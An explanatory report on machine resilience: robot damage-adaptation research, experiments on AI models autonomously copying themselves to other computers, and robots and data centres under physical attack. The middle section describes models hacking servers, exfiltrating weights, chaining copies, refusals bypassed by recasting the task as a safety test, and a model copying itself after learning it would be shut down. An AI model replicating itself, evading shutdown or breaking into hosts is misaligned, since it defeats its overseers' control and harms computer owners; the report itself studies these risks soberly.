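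The task was also only to walk forwards. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that most learning methods for robots need someone to return the robot to its starting state after each trial. These methods also usually ignore the surroundings, although a damaged robot facing a wall should not try walking forwards. Their six-legged robot also starts from a catalogue of simulated movements, but it plans a new route after each movement of a few seconds. It estimates where each movement would take its damaged body, allows for uncertainty in those estimates, and picks one that should bring it nearer the target without a collision. The damaged robot recovered most of its ability to walk and reached a series of targets among obstacles without human help, with less than a minute of computing between movements. However, it already had a map of the arena, and an operator had chosen the targets.

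Newer methods can adapt to damage in only a few seconds. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one neural network to control about 100,000 different simulated robots, with two or four legs and sometimes wheels. The network continuously adjusts its commands according to how the body has responded over the past several seconds, so nobody has to set a threshold for damage.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on real robots that were not used in its training. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two or three seconds. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it first stepped on the spot, then began to swing its thighs widely and walked on its knees. The paper's text says this recovery took seven to eight seconds, but a figure caption says "tens of seconds". The researchers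 report these tests as demonstrations and do not say how many attempts failed. One robot, made to balance on two legs without ankle motors, failed on its first trial and walked stably only on its third.

Faster recovery would matter in a fight. A robot damaged anew every minute would spend nearly all its time searching for a gait with the 2014 method, but only a fraction of it with the 2025 one. Nobody tested repeated damage, however, and it would eventually leave too few working joints for any gait. *LocoFormer* also locked the knee with a software command, which causes none of the incidental damage that a bullet or a falling beam would.

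Researchers are still making simulated damage more realistic. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), a simulated six-legged robot loses a leg without a reset, and the detached pieces stay on the ground as debris. The simulation does not model how materials fracture or how the robot would detect the damage.

All these methods compensate for damage without repairing it. They rely on spare legs or joints and on a working battery and computer, so a six-legged robot that can walk on four legs still stops if someone destroys its only battery.

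### Soft bodies

A soft robot can survive some blows that would break a stiff one. *A Resilient, Untethered Soft Robot* (Tolley, Shepherd and colleagues, 2014) describes a four-legged machine 65 centimetres long, made from silicone, strong fabric and tiny hollow glass spheres. Small onboard compressors pump air into its legs at up to 138 kilopascals, more than half the pressure in a typical car tyre, and it can carry eight kilograms. Its body withstood snow, puddles, limited exposure to flames and being driven over by a car. Reuell's Harvard news article, *Soft robot survives fire and ice*, described it as unscathed after each test.

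It was also slow, and its battery lasted only two hours, according to Engadget's *Watch this soft robot walk through snow and get squished by a car* (2014). Anyone who failed to crush it could wait for the battery to run out. A soft body also protects against only some kinds of attack. Silicone spreads the load of a tyre, but it would do little to shield the controller from a microwave pulse, and a deep enough cut would let the air out of a leg. Chemists have developed rubbers that rejoin after a cut, some only when heated. A robot with such a skin could close a puncture but would still need a new compressor if the old one failed.

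### Bodies made of interchangeable parts

Replacing a failed part is easier if all the parts are alike. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University from identical motorised bars with magnetic ends. Each bar weighs 280 grams, carries its own batteries and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. One bar can only crawl back and forth. Six can form a tetrahedron that moves across the floor by toppling over, and adding a seventh as a walking stick makes it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

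Wyder and colleagues use "robot metabolism" to mean that a robot grows or repairs itself by taking in parts and shedding broken ones, with no help except from robots made of the same parts. They tested two kinds of damage.

In one experiment, structures made of several bars crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge and came apart on landing. The magnetic joints separated before the bars could break, so the pieces could reconnect. A star of three bars recovered its shape in about three minutes, and a six-bar structure that had split in two needed more than four. Several other attempts failed, some because bars rolled away down a slope.

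In the second test, a robot replaced a dead part. Each bar is programmed to shrink and let go when its battery runs low. A tetrahedron with a "dead" walking stick latched on to a spare bar, dropped the old one, toppled over twice to get into position, and picked up the replacement. The exchange took about six minutes. Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to physical self-repair.

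But a person at a keyboard steered the bars in every physical test. The team also built the course to suit them, with carpeted slopes, a ledge and an obstacle to lean on. Folding a flat structure into a tetrahedron was so difficult that the team kept adjusting the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls. No tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulated 20-minute runs that used random commands instead of an operator. Wyder and colleagues infer that one would have formed with enough runs, which may be true but would be little use to a damaged robot. A finished tetrahedron could lift other structures into shape through a slot in a platform, and this worked in three of ten attempts with the final version of the set-up.

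*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, Northwestern University, 2025) describes robots built from parts that can each do more on their own. Each module is a pair of plastic rods joined by a ball that contains a motor, a battery and a circuit board. It can roll at 0.46 metres per second and jump 37 centimetres. Several modules bolted together make a larger robot that walks over gravel, mud and tree roots.

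Yu and colleagues tested resistance to damage by removing modules from a five-module walking robot. They took off one hind leg, then both, and finally everything except a single module. A controller trained for such losses kept the robot moving in all three cases, and moved it further than the original controller did. The controller received no information about which modules were missing and kept sending commands to them. Its training had included the loss of one limb, two limbs and all but one module, so only the exact places of the cuts were new, although Yu and colleagues call the scenarios previously unseen.

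Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), the press release for the published version, makes stronger claims. It describes a severed leg rolling home to rejoin its team and a robot that can survive being chopped in half. Sam Kriegman, who led the work, told Reuters that cutting the robot in two would produce two robots.

That is plausible if the cut goes through the plastic rods, but a cut through a ball would hit the motor, battery or electronics. A separated module could roll on concrete and uneven bricks but not on grass, so a leg lost on a lawn would stay there. If a module does return to the robot, a person has to reattach it with six screws per joint. In the 2025 paper, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their robots "cannot yet autonomously absorb additional modules" or rearrange themselves to repair damage.

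Yu and colleagues also describe the robots as having no single point of failure. But in the tests, a remote computer controlled the modules over WiFi, so jamming the signal or unplugging that computer could have stopped every module at once. They say the control programs are in principle small enough to run on a module's own chip, which would remove this weakness. The modules would then be hardened while joined and distributed once they separate.

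### Where the parts and the power come from

None of these robots made its own motors, chips or batteries, and none found its own energy. Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism in a way that allows the robot to receive energy and finished parts from outside. Their bars contain off-the-shelf components and started each test with charged batteries. They suggest a charging circuit, among other features, for a future version.

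To fully repair its own body, a robot would have to notice a fault, work out which part has failed, obtain a replacement, remove the old part and fit the new one, while keeping itself charged. Laboratory robots have managed several of these steps separately. *LocoFormer* responds to a fault within seconds but cannot replace anything. The Columbia robot can replace a part, but a person decides which one and guides every movement.

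Making the parts is a much bigger problem. Yu and colleagues note that anyone with a 3D printer and a screwdriver can replace a module's rods, but the rods are inert plastic. The motor needs magnets, copper windings and bearings, the battery needs refined chemicals, and the chip needs a fabrication plant. To make all of these, a robot would have to operate, or at least control, a good part of an industrial supply chain. Energy is easier to get. A robot can drive to a charger or carry a solar panel, as some Mars rovers have done, but someone has to keep the charger connected, and a panel wears out like any other part.

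Taking parts from other robots can postpone the problem. Suppose a group of robots has 60 working bars, each with a 1% chance of failing on any day, and can swap bars perfectly without human help. After 100 days, an average of 22 bars still work, enough for three tetrahedra. After about 230 days, the average is six, enough for one. For now, the simplest way to keep such a robot going is for its owner to buy more bars, and the materials for each cost more than $200.

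## Experiments in which AI models copy themselves to other computers

An AI model that loses its computer needs only a copy of its weights and another suitable computer to run again, while a robot with worn-out motors needs somebody to make new ones. People copy models between computers every day, and researchers have begun to test whether a model can copy itself without human help.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish whether a model tries to copy itself from whether it would succeed if it tried. To succeed, a model may need to break into a computer and set up a working copy there. The copy needs the model's weights, the original instructions and a harness, the software that lets a model run commands on a computer and read the results. In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told the model to copy itself,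 so the results are evidence about whether models can copy themselves, not whether they would try without being told to.

### Testing the skills one at a time

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The tasks cover four domains:

- obtaining resources, such as computing power
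- exfiltrating weights, which means copying them out of the place where their owner keeps them
- replicating onto new computers, by installing and starting the model there
- persisting on those computers for a long time

According to UK AISI, the leading models of the day consistently did well at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but had trouble with the identity checks these companies run on new customers. They also struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep their access to the machines. One task asks a model to set up copies of itself across a network, then checks whether a copy can do the same.

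Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The score, pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts works, so a model that fails more than nine times in ten can still score above 50%. Such a low success rate may be enough for a program that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one that gets caught after its first mistake.

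UK AISI does not claim that a model able to do every component task could replicate from start to finish. Each stage adds a chance of failure, and the model would also have to connect the stages. But it may be able to skip some of them. For example, a model that hijacks a computer does not need to pass an identity check.

Models' measured capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to later Institute figures cited by Air and colleagues. The Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously during its tests. SOCK, another self-replication benchmark from 2025, also tested whether copies last. The obstacles included models losing track of earlier context.

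### Copying with access already given

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole copying process but gave the models access to the target computer. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, put 32 models into the same harness and asked each to replicate itself, without telling it how. A model had to:

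1. log in to the target and find out which software was missing
2. transfer its weights and the harness
3. install and start the model
4. start the harness, so that the copy could receive instructions

The copy also had to keep working if the original stopped. Each model had ten attempts, and the largest models had two hours per attempt.

Eleven of the 32 models replicated. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in one of ten attempts, and one with 123 billion succeeded in seven of ten. With so few attempts, the small model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%, and the large model's from 40% to 89%. The link between replication and general ability is better supported than the link with size, because it draws on all 32 models. Only models with an average score above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, replicated.

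Pan and colleagues used open-weight models so that a copy could run without a company's server. Other AI agents send requests to a company's model over the internet. If such an agent copies its harness to another computer, both the original and the copy stop when the company turns off its server.

OpenAI and Google had tested more capable models than these and concluded that the risk of self-replication was low. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. The companies had mostly given their models separate sub-tasks, and Pan and colleagues complain that they published too little about their harnesses for anyone to repeat the work. At each step, the Fudan harness prompted the model to explain the current situation, identify what was missing, record what it had learned and plan three steps ahead. Pan and colleagues thought that planning ahead might help with long tasks. A model's ability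 to copy itself therefore depends partly on the software that people write for it, and a test with a poor harness can underestimate the model.

The team also tried three harder scenarios, with some successes in each. In one, the target computer lacked some of the necessary software, had restricted network access or was short of disk space. In another, the researchers told the model to avoid being shut down. In the third, unlike in the other experiments, nobody asked the model to copy itself. While working on an unrelated task, it came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself to keep pursuing its long-term goal. This is some evidence that models are inclined to copy themselves, but isolated successes do not show how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

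Air and colleagues cite a later study by Zhang and others, in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were put under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. In both studies, the researchers built a situation in which copying was useful and possible.

For safety, Pan and colleagues ran the target as a virtual computer on their own server. Nobody tried to keep the copies out or remove them.

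### Copying after a break-in

Air and colleagues, at the American group Palisade Research, required the model to break in as well. They built four practice websites, each with one common type of security flaw and no additional defences. The model had to find the flaw, use it to get login details for the server behind the site, and install a complete working copy there. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered questions. The team did more than 1,000 runs.

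The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their companies' servers, so they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model attempting the task | Weights it had to install | Took full control of the target | Set up a working copy | Same, counting refusals as failures |
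|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 58% | 33% | 27% |

*Results from Air and colleagues on the first practice website. The third and fourth columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task.*

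The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Almost none of that gain came from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights across in only eight and got the copy working in two. Opus 4.6 was much better at moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run, which are ordinary system administration tasks. It may also have been better at breaking in, but the practice websites were too easy to test this.

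Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in the table, copied itself in 33% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the same success rate, but it had to install a model more than four times as large and do everything in a single session. Qwen3.6-27B could hand the copying over to a second agent, which started with a clear memory. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a data-centre chip in these tests. Air and colleagues note that models of its size can fit on the best consumer graphics cards, but they did not try this.

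Refusals strongly affect some of the results. GPT-5.4 declined 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 15%. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first website, never on the second and 78% of the time on the third. Describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get around Qwen's refusals. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing, so refusals offer little protection against someone who releases such a program on purpose.

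In one experiment, the researchers rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The model broke into the second server through a security flaw, installed a copy of itself, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third server through a different flaw, and the next copy did it to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

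This demonstration does not give a success rate. In a more systematic test of chains, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If these results were independent and each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three targets. An escaped program could try again after a failure, unless the failed attempt led to its detection.

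Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were weak. Real servers often have a firewall, intrusion detection and limits on repeated requests. The practice websites stored login details for the whole server, which real websites rarely do. The prompt also specified where to find the target. Perhaps most important, every target had a chip with enough memory to run the model, and only a small fraction of internet-facing servers do. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and suitably equipped.

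Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in 16 minutes, but a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second would need 13 hours.

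Air and colleagues agree that the transfers are visible, but note that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. The models also transferred and installed the files differently from run to run, so defenders could not rely on one fixed pattern. A company that trains AI may overlook another 100 gigabytes, whereas a dentist's office would have reason to be suspicious but is unlikely to own a suitable chip.

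In a minority of successful runs, the model downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of copying them from the original computer. The researchers had not suggested this. A self-replicating program based on an open-weight model may therefore need to carry only its harness and instructions. A public library could then help to slow the program's spread by withdrawing the weights, though this would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

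### Copying without a data centre

Cheap internet-connected devices are more plentiful than servers with suitable chips, and their owners seldom check what the devices are doing. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of whether a model could spread among such devices. The model would have to find a device, gain the ability to run code on it, transfer its weights, start running there and repeat the process from the new device. The researchers tested parts of this sequence with different models.

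They first bought 15 Android television boxes of little-known brands, at about $55 each, and divided Gemma4-26B-A4B among them. This open-weight Google model has 26 billion parameters, too many for any one box. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 43 minutes for 1,000 tokens.

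The model also needs all 15 boxes at once. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available only 46% of the time. Keeping spare copies of each layer would help, but would take more boxes per running copy of the model.

The researchers also tested whether a small model could get AI software running on unfamiliar equipment. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and several kinds of data-centre chip. Unlike an ordinary worm, whose fixed instructions may fail on a device its author did not foresee, a model can read the error message and try something else. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when it passed notes from one generation to the next.

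The same article gives set-up times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. At 0.39 tokens a second, a model would produce only about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours.

A test on eight virtual Android devices in Google's cloud came closest to complete replication. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread the software to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. The researchers had left each device accessible without a password, and Anthropic describes the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

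GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model roughly a hundredth of its size, on the devices rather than copying itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that GLM-5.2's weights take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and directed the work from there. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The researchers gave the smaller models a way to get help from a larger one, but the smaller models could not use it well.

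In that arrangement, disconnecting the server running GLM-5.2 would have halted the spread, even if all the installed copies kept running. The study's title suggests that a model could do without this kind of weak point. Anthropic did not show a small model copying itself from one cheap device to another. The models that could complete the whole sequence were too large for the devices, and smaller ones that fitted could not do it reliably.

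Anthropic expects this gap to close quickly. It forecasts that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability in this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying models may follow soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic also expects self-copying models to spread slowly at first.

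The forecast is an extrapolation, though only over a few months, and small models have improved fast in other tests. Air and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did in 13% of runs. But a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would only have succeeded on virtual devices that already offered a way in. As UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) points out, a model still needs a way into each real device, and a secure, up-to-date one may not offer any. The forecast could therefore come true without producing a program that spreads far.

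The growth rate of such a program is also uncertain. Anthropic estimates that it would at first double roughly every day, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, but the shortest set-up time Volný reports is longer than a day. Over 30 days, a program that doubled daily could multiply a billionfold if it never ran out of devices, while one that doubled every 150 hours would multiply about 28 times. Defenders could probably deal with the slower program by hand.

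### Hosts and money

A sceptic might accept these results but object that computing power costs money. Renting the data-centre chip that Qwen3.6-27B used costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year. To pay for that honestly, a copy would need an income, an account to hold it, and a way past the identity checks that models struggled with in RepliBench. The rental company could also cancel the account at any time.

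The usual reply is that running a hijacked computer costs the attacker nothing, because its owner already pays for the electricity. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that runs open-weight models on the computers it has taken over and uses them to plan a new attack on each target. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses research on AI worms that run on other people's infrastructure. He puts the overall success rate of a full attack in that research at about 37%, which he considers high enough to be concerning but still poor.

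According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic suggests that a self-copying model might also cover the cost by selling its services on a freelancing site or by using stolen accounts with commercial AI companies. Stolen accounts would remove the need for suitable chips, but the companies could then stop the program by closing the accounts or blocking its requests. The agents that Pan and colleagues left out of their tests could be stopped in the same way.

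A program that hijacks computers doesn't have to pay for them, but it has to find enough useful ones whose owners won't notice. Computers with powerful chips are expensive and usually in use, so a model running on one would slow down the owner's work. Cheap gadgets attract less attention but have very little computing power. Kimwolf is a botnet of more than two million devices, most of them television boxes. Volný reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but that together the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. At the prices given by Air and colleagues, renting 40 of those chips costs $100 to $160 an hour.

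Somebody with a modest budget could rent as much computing power as two million hijacked boxes would provide. The boxes would be much harder to switch off than rented computers, because they would be spread across many homes and no single company could shut them all down. But each copy of the AI model would need about 15 boxes and would run very slowly, so the fleet would be poor at tasks that require quick reactions or long reasoning. It would suit work that divides into many small, independent pieces.

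The supply of hosts also limits how far Palisade's chain could grow. If every copy made another every 54 minutes, one copy could become more than eight billion in about 30 hours. The world does not have eight billion servers with suitable chips, let alone vulnerable ones, so growth would stop long before that. Air and colleagues did not test how quickly a model could find new hosts on the internet, which probably matters much more than how long copying a file takes.

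The experiments also do not measure the removal rate in the birth–death model, which is how quickly defenders would remove the copies. They give some idea of the copying rate, under favourable conditions. No experiment has shown an AI model surviving for long on the open internet while people tried to get rid of it. Palisade's runs ended once a copy worked or could go no further, and the chain ended after three copies. Volný notes that Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a program that spreads by itself among real consumer devices.

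If defenders took a day on average to find and remove each copy, the set-up times on cheap devices alone would keep the program from growing. If they took a month, the program would grow if each copy spread to slightly more than one new host a month.

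## Robots and data centres under physical attack

A model that has copied itself to another computer still depends on hardware that someone can burn, flood or blow up. Machines have faced such dangers in the wrecked reactors at Fukushima, on the front line in Ukraine, and in Amazon data centres in the Persian Gulf that Iranian drones struck in March 2026.

### Robots in the Fukushima reactors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Radiation kept people away from much of the site, so the operator, TEPCO, sent in machines. *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning* (Asama, 2021) counts more than 30 types of robotic technology used in the early years of the response. Some worked very well. Remote-controlled diggers and dump trucks cleared about 20,000 cubic metres of debris from the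 grounds in seven months.

The reactors themselves were much harder. Radiation gradually damages chips and camera sensors, so a robot can absorb a certain total dose before it fails, and how long that takes depends on where it goes. Engineers measure doses to electronics in grays and doses to people in sieverts, and the two numbers are about equal for gamma rays.

| Machine | Dose | Result | Time to reach that dose at 210 sieverts an hour |
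|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, a commercial four-legged robot | 4.13 sieverts | No failure | 71 seconds |
| Up Core, a small commercial computer | 111 grays | Power circuits began to malfunction | 32 minutes |
| TEPCO's 2017 cleaning robot | 1,000 sieverts | Two cameras failed | 4.8 hours |

The figures for Spot and the small computer come from earlier tests cited in *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026). Spot had not failed when its test ended, so its limit may be much higher. Another TEPCO robot measured the rate of 210 sieverts an hour inside reactor 2 in February 2017, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

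The cleaning robot could tolerate about nine times the dose that upset the small computer, but that was not enough for the ten hours of work TEPCO had planned. CBS News reported that its cameras failed after two hours, when it had reached its radiation limit, and it had to turn back. It could still drive, so this was a mission kill in Bryant's terms. The dose it received is uncertain because TEPCO estimated the radiation from noise in the camera's pictures.

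Several other robots failed for reasons that radiation shielding would not have fixed. One was Quince, a tracked, stair-climbing robot. Its engineers found that its ordinary commercial electronics should last more than 100 hours at the radiation level they expected in the reactor buildings. They also found radio would be unreliable there, so they gave it a communication cable. On 20 October 2011, Quince surveyed the fifth floor of the reactor 2 building. The cable failed on the way back, and according to Asama, the robot was left on the third floor. TEPCO later sent in two more robots of the same type.

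In April 2015 TEPCO sent two snake-like robots into reactor 1. The first got stuck after about 10 metres. The second completed its mission, but radiation damaged its camera and TEPCO abandoned it too, according to Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015). By March 2016, five robots had gone into the reactors and not come back (Fortune, 2016). The next year a robot called Scorpion, built to survey the inside of reactor 2, got stuck in deposits on its first trip (Japan Disasters Digital Archive, *Robot stuck in Fukushima No. 2 reactor on 1st try, abandoned*). Scorpion had already sent back the radiation reading used above.

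In two of these five failures the robot got stuck, in one the link broke, and in two radiation damaged the cameras. Five well-publicised cases are too few to give reliable proportions, but they suggest that a robot tough enough to withstand the radiation can still be stopped by rubble.

Later machines have avoided some of these problems. In March 2026, TEPCO flew drones about 10 centimetres square inside the containment structure of reactor 3. The drones filmed an opening that a retrieval device might fit through, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s TEPCO Releases Footage from Fukushima N-Plant Reactor* (2026). A drone can fly over the rubble that traps a wheeled robot, but it has to carry its own power.

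On 2 October 2026 TEPCO began using a remotely operated arm in reactor 2 at Fukushima Daiichi. The arm weighs 4.6 tonnes and reaches up to 22 metres. Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) reports that TEPCO had postponed its use four times. Because the arm enters through an opening and stays attached to its base, it can't get stranded the way a free-moving robot can, though it could still jam. Its first job includes cutting away rails and cables that might block it.

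Progress has still been slow. The Fukushima plant holds hundreds of tonnes of melted fuel. Two earlier rounds with a simpler tool, shaped like a fishing rod, brought out about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, and TEPCO hopes to get several grams with the new arm. Fifteen years of work have produced robots that can enter a damaged reactor, look around and pick up a sample, but people still have to plan each mission, supply the power and replace what breaks.

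### Cheap robots and armoured ones in Ukraine

Soldiers adapt to a robot's design, unlike rubble or radiation. In the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a small four-rotor drone lasted about three flights and a fixed-wing drone about six, according to researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

Ukraine's first-person-view drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by video. In February 2025, RUSI's Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds reported that 60–80% of them failed to reach their targets, for reasons including enemy fire, jamming, technical faults and pilots' mistakes. Even so, Watling and Reynolds credited small drones with 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

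An army can accept a 70% failure rate because the drones are cheap. If each costs roughly $500 and 30% get through, the army spends about $1,700 for every drone that reaches its target, and the target may be worth a thousand times that.

The same reasoning applies to ground robots, which carry supplies, lay mines and fetch the wounded. Suppose a $15,000 supply robot has a 25% chance of being lost on each trip. (These numbers are invented.) For every successful trip, the army loses an average of $5,000 worth of robots:

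price × chance of loss ÷ chance of success = $15,000 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75

An armoured version costing $60,000 would have to get its chance of loss below about 8% to do the job more cheaply. The armour would also add weight, reducing the robot's range or cargo. An army that buys four cheap robots can send them by different routes, or change the design of the next batch once the enemy has learned to stop the first.

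Armour works against individual hits. Watling and Reynolds found that most drones that struck armoured vehicles failed to destroy them, but an attacker can send more. If 30% of drones arrive and one in five of those disables the vehicle (the second figure is a guess), stopping it takes about 17 drones on average, or some $8,300. That is much less than the price of a tank but more than the price of a $5,000 robot, so a low price gives a robot some protection.

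Armour is worth much more when a robot carries a person. In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion described using a ground robot called MAUL to fetch a wounded soldier who had been trapped behind Russian lines for about a month. Several earlier attempts had failed. MAUL has an armoured capsule and costs roughly $20,000. The battalion said the robot ran over a mine during the mission and kept going on a damaged wheel. A cheaper, unarmoured robot might have made sense for carrying ammunition, because ammunition can be replaced.

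This was a single rescue, and Ukrainian units publicise their successes more readily than their losses, so it does not show how often armoured robots get through. In this case, though, a little armour was worth the cost, and the robot was still cheap by military standards.

### Stopping a robot without breaking it

A remotely operated robot stops being useful when it loses its link to its operator, even if it is undamaged. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took the satellite internet service Starlink offline worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the whole front. Drones and ground robots that relied on it all lost contact with their operators at once. The satellite network is therefore a shared point of failure for machines spread over hundreds of kilometres.

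Jamming does the same thing locally. Both armies have responded with drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, but the fibre can snag or break, which is roughly what happened to Quince. A robot with its whole control program on board needs neither kind of link, but it has to cope alone with anything the program doesn't cover.

Energy is another limit. A Ukrainian unit reported that one of its ground robots, armed with a machine gun, held a position for 45 days in 2025. People had to service and rearm it about every two days, so an enemy who kept them away for a week could have stopped the robot without hitting it.

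Stopping a robot in these ways is often cheaper than destroying it, and safer if it is carrying explosives or standing in a crowd. But the effect may not last, because the robot can move again once its signal returns or its battery is recharged. Whoever stops a dangerous robot this way still has to reach it and remove its battery, or at least make sure that nobody else gets there first. A robot stuck in a reactor is an exception, because nobody can get to it.

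### What the drones did to Amazon's data centres

A data centre cannot be moved or hidden. Analysts told DefenseScoop that strikes in the Gulf in 2026 were probably the first publicly confirmed case of combat damage to a data centre owned by a large American cloud company. The owner was Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and storage to businesses and governments.

AWS groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate clusters of one or more data centres. If one data centre fails, others in the zone can take over its work, and customers can also spread their programs across zones.

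On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. According to an AWS statement quoted by 404 Media, the fire department shut off both the power supply and the generators while it fought the fire, so the backup generators could not keep the data centre running.

AWS confirmed the next day that drones were responsible. In a statement reproduced in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, the company said drones had directly struck two sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had also caused damage. It reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

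Two of AWS's three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the other two (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). heise's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* gives AWS's count of 25 services interrupted and 34 more affected.

According to an internal Amazon document, one site had major structural damage and three to four centimetres of water on the floor. JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, lists 14 racks of rented servers and five other racks as offline. A large data centre can hold thousands of racks. If that early count was even roughly complete, the loss of power, cooling and safe access probably did more to shut the zone down than the destruction of servers.

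The document also seems to differ from AWS's public statement that drones directly struck two sites. According to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, the document recorded a direct hit on one of the Dubai sites and only an indirect hit, with a smaller fire, on another.

Repairs took far longer than they would after an ordinary power failure, partly because the attacks continued. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and damage to a second zone there in April made the whole region unavailable. At the end of April, Amazon still expected recovery to take several more months.

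In September AWS said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers' data was permanently lost. In late October, nearly eight months after the first strike, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and had promised its next Bahrain update in early 2027.

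### The customers who moved

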